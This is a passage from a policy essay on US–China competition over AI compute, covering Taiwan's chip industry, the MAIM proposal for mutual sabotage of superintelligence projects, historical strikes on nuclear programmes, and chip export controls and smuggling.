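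Costs on that scale should make any government hesitate, but they may not be decisive. McCallion thinks Beijing would accept them if it believed it was about to lose the chance of unification. The Council on Foreign Relations has also questioned whether China's reliance on Taiwanese chips would prevent a war. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes a tabletop exercise with American officials and companies that depend on chips, which found generally no good short-term response to a loss of Taiwan's output. RAND concludes that the countries best able to withstand the loss would have the advantage. China is more exposed to chip shortages than the United States, which supports the idea that its reliance on Taiwanese chips deters an attack.

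AI could weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield", the protection its chip industry gives it against attack. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that the shield worked while both China and the United States could buy Taiwan's best chips. American export controls have since cut China off from many of them, so China has less to lose if production stops, while the United States has more to lose because its lead in AI depends on that production. If Chinese leaders came to fear an insurmountable American advantage, an attack could seem to offer both unification and a more equal contest in AI.

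They argue that an attack on Taiwan would do less harm to American AI as TSMC builds plants abroad, so if China wanted to do such harm, it should act early. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. The calculation above is consistent with the argument for acting early, since China's relative gain shrinks with every additional chip that the United States can get elsewhere.

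Cutting off the supply of Taiwan's chips would have to last a year or more to make a large difference. If the Chinese government expected a decisive American breakthrough within six months, stopping new chips would come too late to prevent it, and if it expected the breakthrough in ten years, it would have time to build up its own chip industry. An attack on Taiwan for the sake of compute therefore makes most sense to leaders who expect the breakthrough in perhaps one to four years and can tolerate the risk of a major war.

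Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call Taiwan's status fundamentally political for China and expect politics to remain the main influence on its decisions. They also qualify their argument by noting China's weak economy, doubts about its armed forces' readiness, and the possibility that Beijing regards talk of AGI as hype. They therefore describe an additional motive, which would matter most if Beijing was already close to using force.

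In a September 2026 reply to this line of thinking, Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that competition over AI has changed Taiwan's importance to Washington more than to Beijing. China wanted the island long before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his legacy to unification. She also points out that China is preparing to build its AI industry without Taiwan's foundries, which would make little sense if it planned to seize them.

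Her main evidence is a proposal that the Financial Times reported in July. According to The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry asked companies about rules that would stop foreign manufacturers, including TSMC, from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. The ministry wanted to keep Chinese technology from the West, and the rules could go into the next revision of its list of restricted exports. Xataka's *China va a hacer todo lo posible por ganar la carrera* adds that Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance would have to rely on Chinese fabs, which lag at the leading edge and aren't ready for the extra demand. The ministry had not made a final decision when these reports appeared.

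Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI* reported in November 2025 that Beijing was requiring new data centres with any state funding to use Chinese AI chips. Since Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, the rule also reduces China's dependence on the island.

However, China isn't leaving entirely by choice. Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* reports that after Washington closed a loophole in its rules, TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and directed them to much older manufacturing processes. In November 2026 the United States also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that Tencent may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese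 suppliers, but that those suppliers can't keep up with demand. If China is losing access to TSMC's factories anyway, it gives up little by forbidding its companies to use them.

Hsiao's evidence is also much more relevant to seizure than to denial. A country planning to capture TSMC would want its companies to keep designing chips for TSMC's processes, whereas one planning to destroy or blockade TSMC would first want them to stop depending on it. China's turn to its own foundries is therefore consistent with a plan for denial, but it is just as consistent with wanting protection from American sanctions. Outsiders can track how far the shift has gone. As long as Chinese fabs can't meet demand, losing Taiwan would still hurt China's own AI companies.

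### Would the United States fight for the chips?

AI strengthens Washington's interest in Taiwan, whether or not it strengthens Beijing's. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* (2025) reports that a House committee hearing on the future of AI in September 2025 covered both the speed of AI progress and the importance of Taiwanese chips. Hsiao wants American leaders to use their country's dependence on these chips to argue, at home and in Beijing, for stability in the Taiwan Strait.

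Goldstein (2026), in *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that a stronger US interest in peace could turn into a willingness to go to war. TSMC is investing $250 billion in American plants, and he warns that this may come to look like a large bribe for military protection. He argues that chips can't justify fighting a highly motivated nuclear power close to its own coast.

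McCallion makes a similar case in more detail, arguing that a war between great powers would do far more damage than any shortage of chips. He adds that American efforts to deter China could convince Beijing that it would soon lose its chance to use force, and so provoke the attack they were meant to prevent. He would rather lower tensions and use the time to find other sources of chips. Both men write from the perspective of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint.

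Collins and Erickson want the United States to strengthen deterrence urgently, and chips are only one of their reasons. They also expect a Chinese takeover to shut American companies out of Asian trade, break up American alliances and encourage countries such as Japan and South Korea to develop nuclear weapons. Someone who accepts those predictions could support defending Taiwan even if it made no chips.

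Protecting the chip supply is, on its own, a stronger reason for the United States to deter an invasion of Taiwan than to fight one. If the threat of American intervention prevents an attack, the fabs keep running. Once an invasion has begun, the fabs could be destroyed even if American forces save the island. The United States would also still have several times as much compute as China, so losing Taiwan's output would not by itself put China ahead in AI.

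A blockade would give American leaders a harder choice, because the factories would still be intact and breaking the blockade might restore supply. Leaders who expected an intelligence explosion within a year or two would find it hardest to wait. If the United States lost nine-tenths of its planned additions, it would fall about 1.6 million H100-equivalents further behind its plans each month, which is nearly as much compute as China has installed in total.

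## Would states attack a rival's data centres instead?

Stopping Taiwan's chip output would not make a large difference for most of a year. A government that expected its rival to make a decisive breakthrough sooner would have to attack the chips that rival had already installed, and most of the world's installed chips are in the United States. Such an attack could start a war between nuclear powers. Even so, one much-discussed proposal holds that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace.

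### How mutual sabotage might keep the peace

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes great powers that watch one another's most advanced AI projects and threaten to disable any that could upset the balance of power. Rivals have reason to fear such a project because its owner may be able to dominate them if it succeeds, and everyone is in danger if the owner loses control of the AI.

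A state might begin by covertly interfering with a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and physical damage to data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect stability because nobody gains from starting a bid for dominance that rivals are sure to sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) later gave the clearest example of a trigger for such attacks, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI research runs entirely without people, unlike today's AI-assisted research.

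The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM they threaten to act before a rival finishes its project. Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks this reverses the logic of the Cold War. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he says the nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM requires both sides to be able to strike first and to keep threatening to do so.

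Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ. They answer that states will want to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whether or not anyone writes a doctrine about it, so it is better to agree on thresholds, inspections and graduated responses beforehand. They hope this would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can set up a sturdier arrangement. MAIM therefore combines a prediction that states will make these threats with advice on making them less dangerous, and the prediction could be right even if the advice is bad.

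### Can a government see what its rival is doing?

A state can't sabotage a project in time unless it knows how far the project has got. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is serving customers or running thousands of automated AI researchers. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and buildings are also a poor guide to progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much as hardware. DeepSeek's January 2025 model surprised senior American officials for this reason.

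Arnold worries that governments could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. Washington might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and sabotage what was really a national cloud-computing service. Or American spies might miss a new kind of model and never respond. Each government would also know that the other might panic, which would give both a reason to strike first.

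Even a small monthly risk of a false alarm becomes large over several years. Suppose each of two governments has a 1% chance each month of wrongly concluding that the other has crossed the line. If the errors are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them makes this mistake within five years. A false alarm need not lead to an attack, since cautious leaders would look for confirmation, but they would have less time to do so if they thought the breakthrough was weeks away.

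Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody has to rely on spies alone. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that gives only its author's views, argues that this is circular. A state must be able to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them, but under MAIM it needs that threat to obtain the inspections that would detect them. It could instead threaten something else that the rival values, but that would be blackmail on a much larger scale.

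Arnold thinks Chinese spies have an easier task than American ones, because security at American laboratories is lax and China watches its own laboratories more closely. Beijing might then judge American progress fairly well while Washington guessed about China's. If American companies improved their security to prevent theft, they would also make it harder for China to confirm that nothing alarming was going on.

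### Which step would be the last straw?

A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a country could move towards superintelligence without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. For example, the share of Anthropic's research that AI systems did largely on their own rose from about 1% to 26% in 2026, and no figure in between would have been an obvious threshold for China to set.

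MIRI adds that developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do. A model trained to write better software is probably better at AI research too, and it may improve further when engineers give it new tools after training. A rule against self-improving AI would therefore have to cover much ordinary development, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to allow.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats often work. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. IAPS gives the example of Russia, which is more careful because it doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft.

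AI differs from these examples because an AI company sells better AI and so can't stay well clear of it, whereas a Russian pilot can easily stay well clear of NATO airspace. A vague line would either restrict most of the industry or be ignored until somebody attacked.

The line might also come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks. MIRI's essay proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Outsiders could monitor such a line far more easily, but it would bring the confrontation forward by years. The United States also already has about seven times as much compute as China, so American companies may have crossed almost any line that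 Beijing would choose.

Mazarr doubts there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, earlier in some fields than others, and thinks leaders who see this will be less tempted by violence. He admits that what leaders believe will matter at least as much as what is true. The second fear behind MAIM, loss of control, has already had a mild test. After the Hugging Face break-in, Chinese writers called for tighter controls, and there is no public evidence that Beijing sabotaged anything.

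### How much delay could an attack buy?

Any one data centre holds only a small part of a great power's compute. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND paper (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), argues that neither rival could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Covert attacks reach even fewer targets. MIRI's essay notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved copy, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The essay also gives a first-hand account of several tabletop exercises in which players sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development but never stopped it.

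Hendrycks and Khoja think critics underrate how exposed the industry is to attack. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies can't easily move them underground. Hardening them would take years and use money and effort that a company in a race needs for research.

The effect of even a very destructive attack fades if new chips keep arriving. Suppose a country's compute would triple every year and an attacker destroys half of what is installed. The table compares this attack with a complete halt to new deliveries, which was the aim of the blockade in the last section. It shows what percentage of its planned compute the country would have in each case.

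| Time after the attack | Half the chips destroyed, deliveries continue | No chips destroyed, deliveries stop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 months | 62% | 76% | 38% |
| 6 months | 71% | 58% | 29% |
| 12 months | 83% | 33% | 17% |

The destruction does the most harm on the first day, and the victim regains its original stock of chips in about four and a half months. From then on, halting deliveries would have done more harm. To keep the victim below its original stock for six months, the attacker would have to destroy about 73% of it. These figures assume that the victim has buildings and power for new chips, so damage to either would lengthen the recovery.

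The victim could also protect its research by diverting compute from other work. A company such as OpenAI, which spends about half its compute on running models, could in principle lose half its chips, cut off its customers and continue its research at full speed. An attacker who wanted to slow research would therefore have to destroy well over half the compute of each leading laboratory, and stop the government from lending the laboratories other companies' chips.

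If an intelligence explosion is short, even a three-month delay might be decisive. A country three months behind could catch up, provided its own data centres survived. An attack on data centres is therefore most useful to a country that is close behind, and much less useful to one that is years behind and needs a longer delay.

Defences could also change the timing. If the United States began to disperse and harden its data centres, as Mazarr and Frelinger and Mueller recommend, attacks would eventually achieve less. But Beijing might see construction begin and conclude that sabotage would work for only another year or two. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that a rival could interpret as preparation to race. Both sides have a point, because defences may hasten an attack during construction even though they discourage one once finished.

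### Would the threat stop anyone?

If sabotage only delays a project, a determined government may decide to carry on. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses roughly as much by abandoning its project to avoid sabotage as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it may as well try.

A little algebra shows how demanding this makes MAIM. Let G be what a state would gain by reaching superintelligence first, compared with holding back, and let L be the extra loss it suffers if it tries and rivals stop it. If q is the chance that they do stop it, trying is unattractive only when:

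q > G/(G + L)

If the prize (G) is worth ten times the extra loss (L), the chance that sabotage succeeds (q) has to be above 91% to deter a state. If rivals would also punish the state in other ways, so that L is as large as G, a 50% chance is enough. This is why MIRI's author expects MAIM to drift from sabotage towards wider threats, which are more frightening but also more likely to start a war. Cautious leaders might give up at a lower q, since they may dislike a gamble even when its average result is favourable.

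Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A government that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose slower methods that alarmed its rivals less. If it kept hardening its project and refusing inspections after several warnings, its rivals would at least know it was determined to race.

### Would the retaliation stay limited?

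An attacker can't be sure how its victim will respond. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre in the United States would be far more provocative. Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American domination later to the risk of nuclear war now.

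Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states reduce this danger by starting with small attacks, which show resolve and give the victim a chance to negotiate. They also argue that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, since a developer will fear sabotage whatever its source. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because a small attack can serve as a warning only if the victim knows who carried it out and why. An anonymous attack might look like an accident, a crime or the start of a war, and the victim wouldn't know whom to negotiate with.

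The attacker might also have to hurry. Rehman and colleagues note that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could use it to block them. Each state would therefore want to strike while it still could, and Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This is the most serious objection to MAIM, because it would apply even if governments could see each other's projects clearly.

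Oscar Delaney of IAPS estimates the probability that MAIM will describe what happens, taking the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and in that case a 60% chance that Washington backs down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives his overall estimate of about 25%.

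The same numbers also imply a 42% chance of successful Chinese attacks and about a 17% chance that such attacks occur and Washington refuses to back down, though he doesn't spell this out. These are one researcher's guesses, and 42% seems high given how much China would risk, but anyone who finds the 25% persuasive has to accept the 17% too.

Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to concede if China offered to slow its own AI development at the same time. Without that offer, Chinese sabotage would look like an attempt to overtake the United States. He also lists reasons Washington might not concede, such as a belief that China was bluffing or a fear of looking weak.

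### What happened to nuclear programmes?

States have faced a similar choice when a rival was building nuclear weapons. They have attacked such programmes several times and considered doing so on several other occasions.

| Programme | What rivals did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1943–44 | The Allies sabotaged and bombed a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway | Production resumed within months of the sabotage, but later attacks ended it |
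| Soviet Union, late 1940s | Some Americans argued for preventive war, but the government rejected it | No attack |
| China, 1960s | American officials, and later Soviet ones, discussed strikes | No attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | The reactor never ran, but Iraq started a secret enrichment programme |
| Pakistan, 1980s | India considered a strike | No attack |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States prepared options for a strike | No attack, and a negotiated freeze |
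| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor | No known reconstruction |
| Iran, about 2010 and in 2025 | Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, and Israel and the United States later bombed nuclear sites | Iran replaced the centrifuges, and American estimates of the delay from the bombing ran from months to about two years |

Rivals attacked four of these eight programmes. The real proportion is probably lower, because air raids are hard to hide but rejected plans can stay secret. None of the four targets had nuclear weapons at the time. The programmes that were not attacked include those of the Soviet Union and China, where the attacker would have faced a long war or worse, and North Korea, whose artillery could reach Seoul. The best-known attack on a nuclear-armed state's programme came in 1991, when Iraq, already losing a war, fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona and missed.

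The United States and China would be much more dangerous to attack than Iraq or Syria. On this record, neither is likely to launch missiles at the other's data centres, though covert sabotage is more plausible. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states act against programmes they fear, but their comparison with Iran mainly shows strong states acting against weaker ones.

Strikes on nuclear programmes have delayed them by very different amounts. Syria's programme depended on one reactor and apparently ended with it. Iraq's moved out of sight after the Israeli raid, and historians still argue over whether the raid slowed it or made Saddam Hussein more determined. A leading AI developer resembles Iraq after the raid more than Syria, because it has many sites, skilled staff and a government with a strong interest in its survival. Unlike a bomb programme, it also has copies of its most valuable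 product.

### Iran's attacks in the Gulf

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Amazon reported that drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and knocked out power supplies, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage. The company warned of a long recovery and urged customers to move their work to other regions. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* claims that the attacks also knocked some American military capabilities offline.

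So ordinary weapons can disable a commercial data centre, and at least one government is willing to use them to do so. Delaney wrote before the attacks that striking a rival's civilian AI projects was far outside the accepted rules of international conduct, but those rules may now be a little weaker.

But Iran's choice is weak evidence of what China or the United States would do. Iran has no nuclear weapons, was already fighting, and hit buildings in neighbouring countries rather than in the United States. It therefore didn't have to decide whether a data centre was worth starting a war over. The facilities were also part of a general cloud service, whose customers could go elsewhere, so the outages don't show how long a strike would delay the training of a leading model.

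### Did a Washington think tank call for bombing China?

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank with close ties to the American government, published a study by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. Several outlets reported it as a call to bomb Chinese data centres. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated summary on a site that tracks AI incidents, refers to a recommendation that critics found reckless.

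In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes instead recommends that the government run a scenario exercise to work out at what point, and by what means, it might act against a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends talking to China about AI, tracking the inputs to AGI and the capabilities of the leading systems, and preparing to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first. He doubts that being first would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, and this makes an attack harder to justify.

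Stokes does, however, discuss missile strikes as a last resort after sabotage and cyberattacks, and Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes him as calling that option "the most dangerous". According to Azernews, he also wants Washington to work out what intelligence would justify each more aggressive step. It is sensible to settle this before a crisis, since officials who have never discussed it may accept weak evidence under pressure.

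Even planning can alarm a rival. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* treated the study as advocacy, stressed the think tank's links to officials, and suggested that its ideas could become policy. A Chinese planner who read only the headlines would have concluded that influential Americans wanted to bomb his country's data centres. If Washington ran the exercise and news leaked, Beijing might hide or harden its projects, which American analysts could mistake for preparation to race.

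### Do states with little compute have more to gain?

Russia can't hope to win a race to build superintelligence. All countries other than the United States and China share about 18% of the world's compute, and Russia has only a small part of that. Delaney therefore suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such a country might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

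A state with few data centres also has little to fear from retaliation in kind. China would risk its own AI industry by attacking America's, while Russia has almost none to lose. Stealing a model would narrow the gap for China but help Russia less, because Russia has few chips to run it on. In a reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone apparently on the proposal's side counts theft as a form of MAIM because it also reduces the leader's advantage. If theft does count, Russia lacks the mildest form of MAIM and has to rely more on destructive ones.

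The United States could, however, respond to an attack on its data centres by hitting Russian bases, ships or power stations rather than Russian data centres. Russia also has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, so even if it loses the AI race, it can still make invading it suicidal. The preventive-war model also implies that Russia has little reason to start a war, because a state that would probably lose a war today gains little by starting one. If Russia does act, sabotage is more likely than war because it takes fewer resources and is easier to deny.

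Russia would also have to consider who would benefit from an attack. Crippling American AI alone could leave China in the lead, and Russia would then depend on a neighbour with a much larger economy. Attacking Chinese AI as well would make an enemy of Russia's most important partner. Russia might do better to let China take the risk of confronting the United States, and ask for access to Chinese AI in return for its support.

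## Does cutting off a rival's chips delay a crisis or provoke one?

Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking machines or related technology to a foreign country, and they can deny a rival compute without military force. The United States has used them against China since October 2022, so we can see some of their effects. They could postpone a crisis by leaving China too weak to challenge the United States. They could also cause one if Chinese leaders concluded that their position would only get worse and that they had little trade left to lose. So far China has responded with its own controls and with negotiation, not force. But its leaders don't seem to expect an intelligence explosion, so we can't tell from their response so far how they would react if they did.

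### From the A100 to the H200

The controls target AI more than the chip industry, as CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* stresses. Early rules applied to particular companies, such as Huawei. In October 2022 the Commerce Department stopped sales to China of any chip above set limits on arithmetic speed and on the speed of the links between chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls this a decisive shift. Washington also restricted the machines China would need to make such chips itself.

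Nvidia responded by designing chips that just met the limits. The A800 and H800 had slower links but about the same arithmetic speed as the chips they replaced, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them in a year. Washington banned both in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but plenty of memory bandwidth, and sold about 1.5 million of them. By arithmetic speed, those amount to 224,000 H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference, so that figure understates what China got. In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted more chipmaking machines and also high-bandwidth memory, which has since limited Huawei's output.

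President Trump has changed course several times on chip sales to China. In April 2025 his administration required licences for Nvidia's H20, which ended sales. It relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200. That chip is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the American think tank IFP.

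Under the rule that followed in January 2026, officials review each application. Shipments to China can't exceed half of what American customers receive, an outside laboratory must test the chips in the United States, and the government collects a 25% tariff. That month, Congress also showed growing interest in stopping Chinese companies from renting advanced chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these moves as mixed signals about Washington's goals.

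The US licensed chip sales to China, but few chips reached Chinese data centres. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had licences but deliveries were negligible. Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

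In November Nvidia disclosed that it had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in one quarter. It also said it had stopped shipping them, but not why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Together these figures imply a price of about $4,000 a chip, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may have sold most of the chips in other quarters, or the count may be wrong. If the count is right, Beijing was leaving compute idle equal to almost a third of what China has installed, which a government expecting an intelligence explosion would be unlikely to do.

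Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule to close this route. BIS (2026) said the rule would bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments.

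Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. BIS also claims such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which surprised companies that had built data centres to offer them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

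### How much compute have the controls cost China?

ChinaTalk divides its estimate of the compute available to China, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, by how Chinese companies obtained it.

| Source of the compute | Estimate in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
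| Rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million inside China. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese official's claim of 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit calculations, or half as many if they counted 8-bit ones, as ChinaTalk does. The official figure is therefore either close to the total from the table or less than half of it.

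Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China from the chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains and from what brokers sell inside China. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI can only guess what share of smuggling comes to light, so it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. In September 2026 it found another sign of smuggling. China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over two years, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Tighter controls also encourage smuggling. While the H20 was banned, smugglers reportedly brought in more than $1 billion of chips in about three months.

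How much compute the controls have denied China depends on what it would have bought without them. Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that China and a few other restricted countries had usually provided 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept that share of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, it would have 4 to 5 million. On ChinaTalk's figures, the controls would then have reduced the compute inside its borders by 55–64%, or its total compute by about 30–43% if rented chips count. The true loss is probably smaller, because American companies have increased their spending so fast that China's share would have fallen anyway.

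The controls matter more for new chips than for those already installed. IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. With unlimited H200 sales, the ratio would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7. The range is wide partly because IFP didn't know how much China would buy or how soon American developers would use faster, less precise arithmetic that the H200 doesn't support. Huawei can't fill the gap soon. Even on very generous assumptions, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's output will fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027.

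Chinese executives admit that the chip shortage hurts. The head of Huawei's cloud business said in 2024 that nobody would deny it, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that DeepSeek delayed a model because it lacked compute. But China's best models are only about six months behind the best American ones. One reason is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, which CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes as a way around the controls. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. The controls have therefore reduced China's compute much more than the quality of its models. That could change during an intelligence explosion, when chips would matter more and the leader's best models might stay secret.

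### What China won with rare earths

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, missiles and electronics. In December 2024, just after the Biden administration expanded its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It put export controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced his global tariffs, and on more in October.

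This pressure won concessions from Washington. The United States stopped sales of chip-design software to China in May 2025 and lifted the ban in July, after Beijing agreed to resume rare-earth exports. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said resuming H20 sales to China was part of the same deal. In late October Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea. China paused its newest controls for a year, while the United States lowered tariffs and suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. Trump approved H200 sales to China a few weeks later, but minerals may not have been the reason, since Nvidia had been lobbying for the approval for months.

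The truce survived the remote-access rule of November 2026, at least for the first weeks. Beijing had already extended its pause on rare-earth controls until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Days after the rule took effect, Beijing also extended its pause on the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports, until 27 January. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the analyst Bonnie Glaser points out that China has kept its general licensing system and its ban on sales to the American military. Beijing can therefore tighten supply again within weeks.

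Chinese officials threatened countermeasures against the new rule, but Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen the same week. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thinks Beijing blames divisions within the administration and sees Trump as its best hope of preventing more controls.

China can retaliate without force by restricting mineral exports, which makes a military crisis over chips less likely for now. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that this leverage may shrink. As other countries open mines and refineries, Beijing could still be short of chips and have fewer peaceful ways to get them.

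### Weakening a rival without cornering it

In the preventive-war model from earlier, whether chip controls provoke an attack depends on how suddenly they weaken China. With the model's original numbers, an attack never becomes worthwhile if controls cut China's chance of winning from 50% to 30% in four equal steps, but it does if the same loss happens in a single year. Slow, predictable controls are therefore much safer than sudden ones that achieve the same result.

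Controls also affect what a rival would lose by going to war. In the model, leaders with less to lose attack on weaker evidence of decline, so a country already shut out of trade would be quicker to start a war. But chip controls alone change the potential loss very little. At the rate Nvidia reported in November, legal chip sales to China would be worth about $10 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of the estimated first-year cost of a war over Taiwan. China's exports to the United States are also still worth far more than the chips it buys. If controls provoke a war, it will be because of what Chinese leaders expect to lose in AI, not because they have no trade left to protect.

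### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether trade prevents war. Liberals argue that trading partners have too much to lose by fighting. Realists reply that dependence makes a state vulnerable, so it may fight to secure its supplies. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland argues that either side can be right, depending on what leaders expect. A dependent state has good reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but it may go to war if it expects its partner to cut it off.

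Suppose trade is worth B to a state while it lasts, the state would lose L if its partner ended it, and s is the chance that it continues. The expected value of trade is then:

s × B − (1 − s) × L

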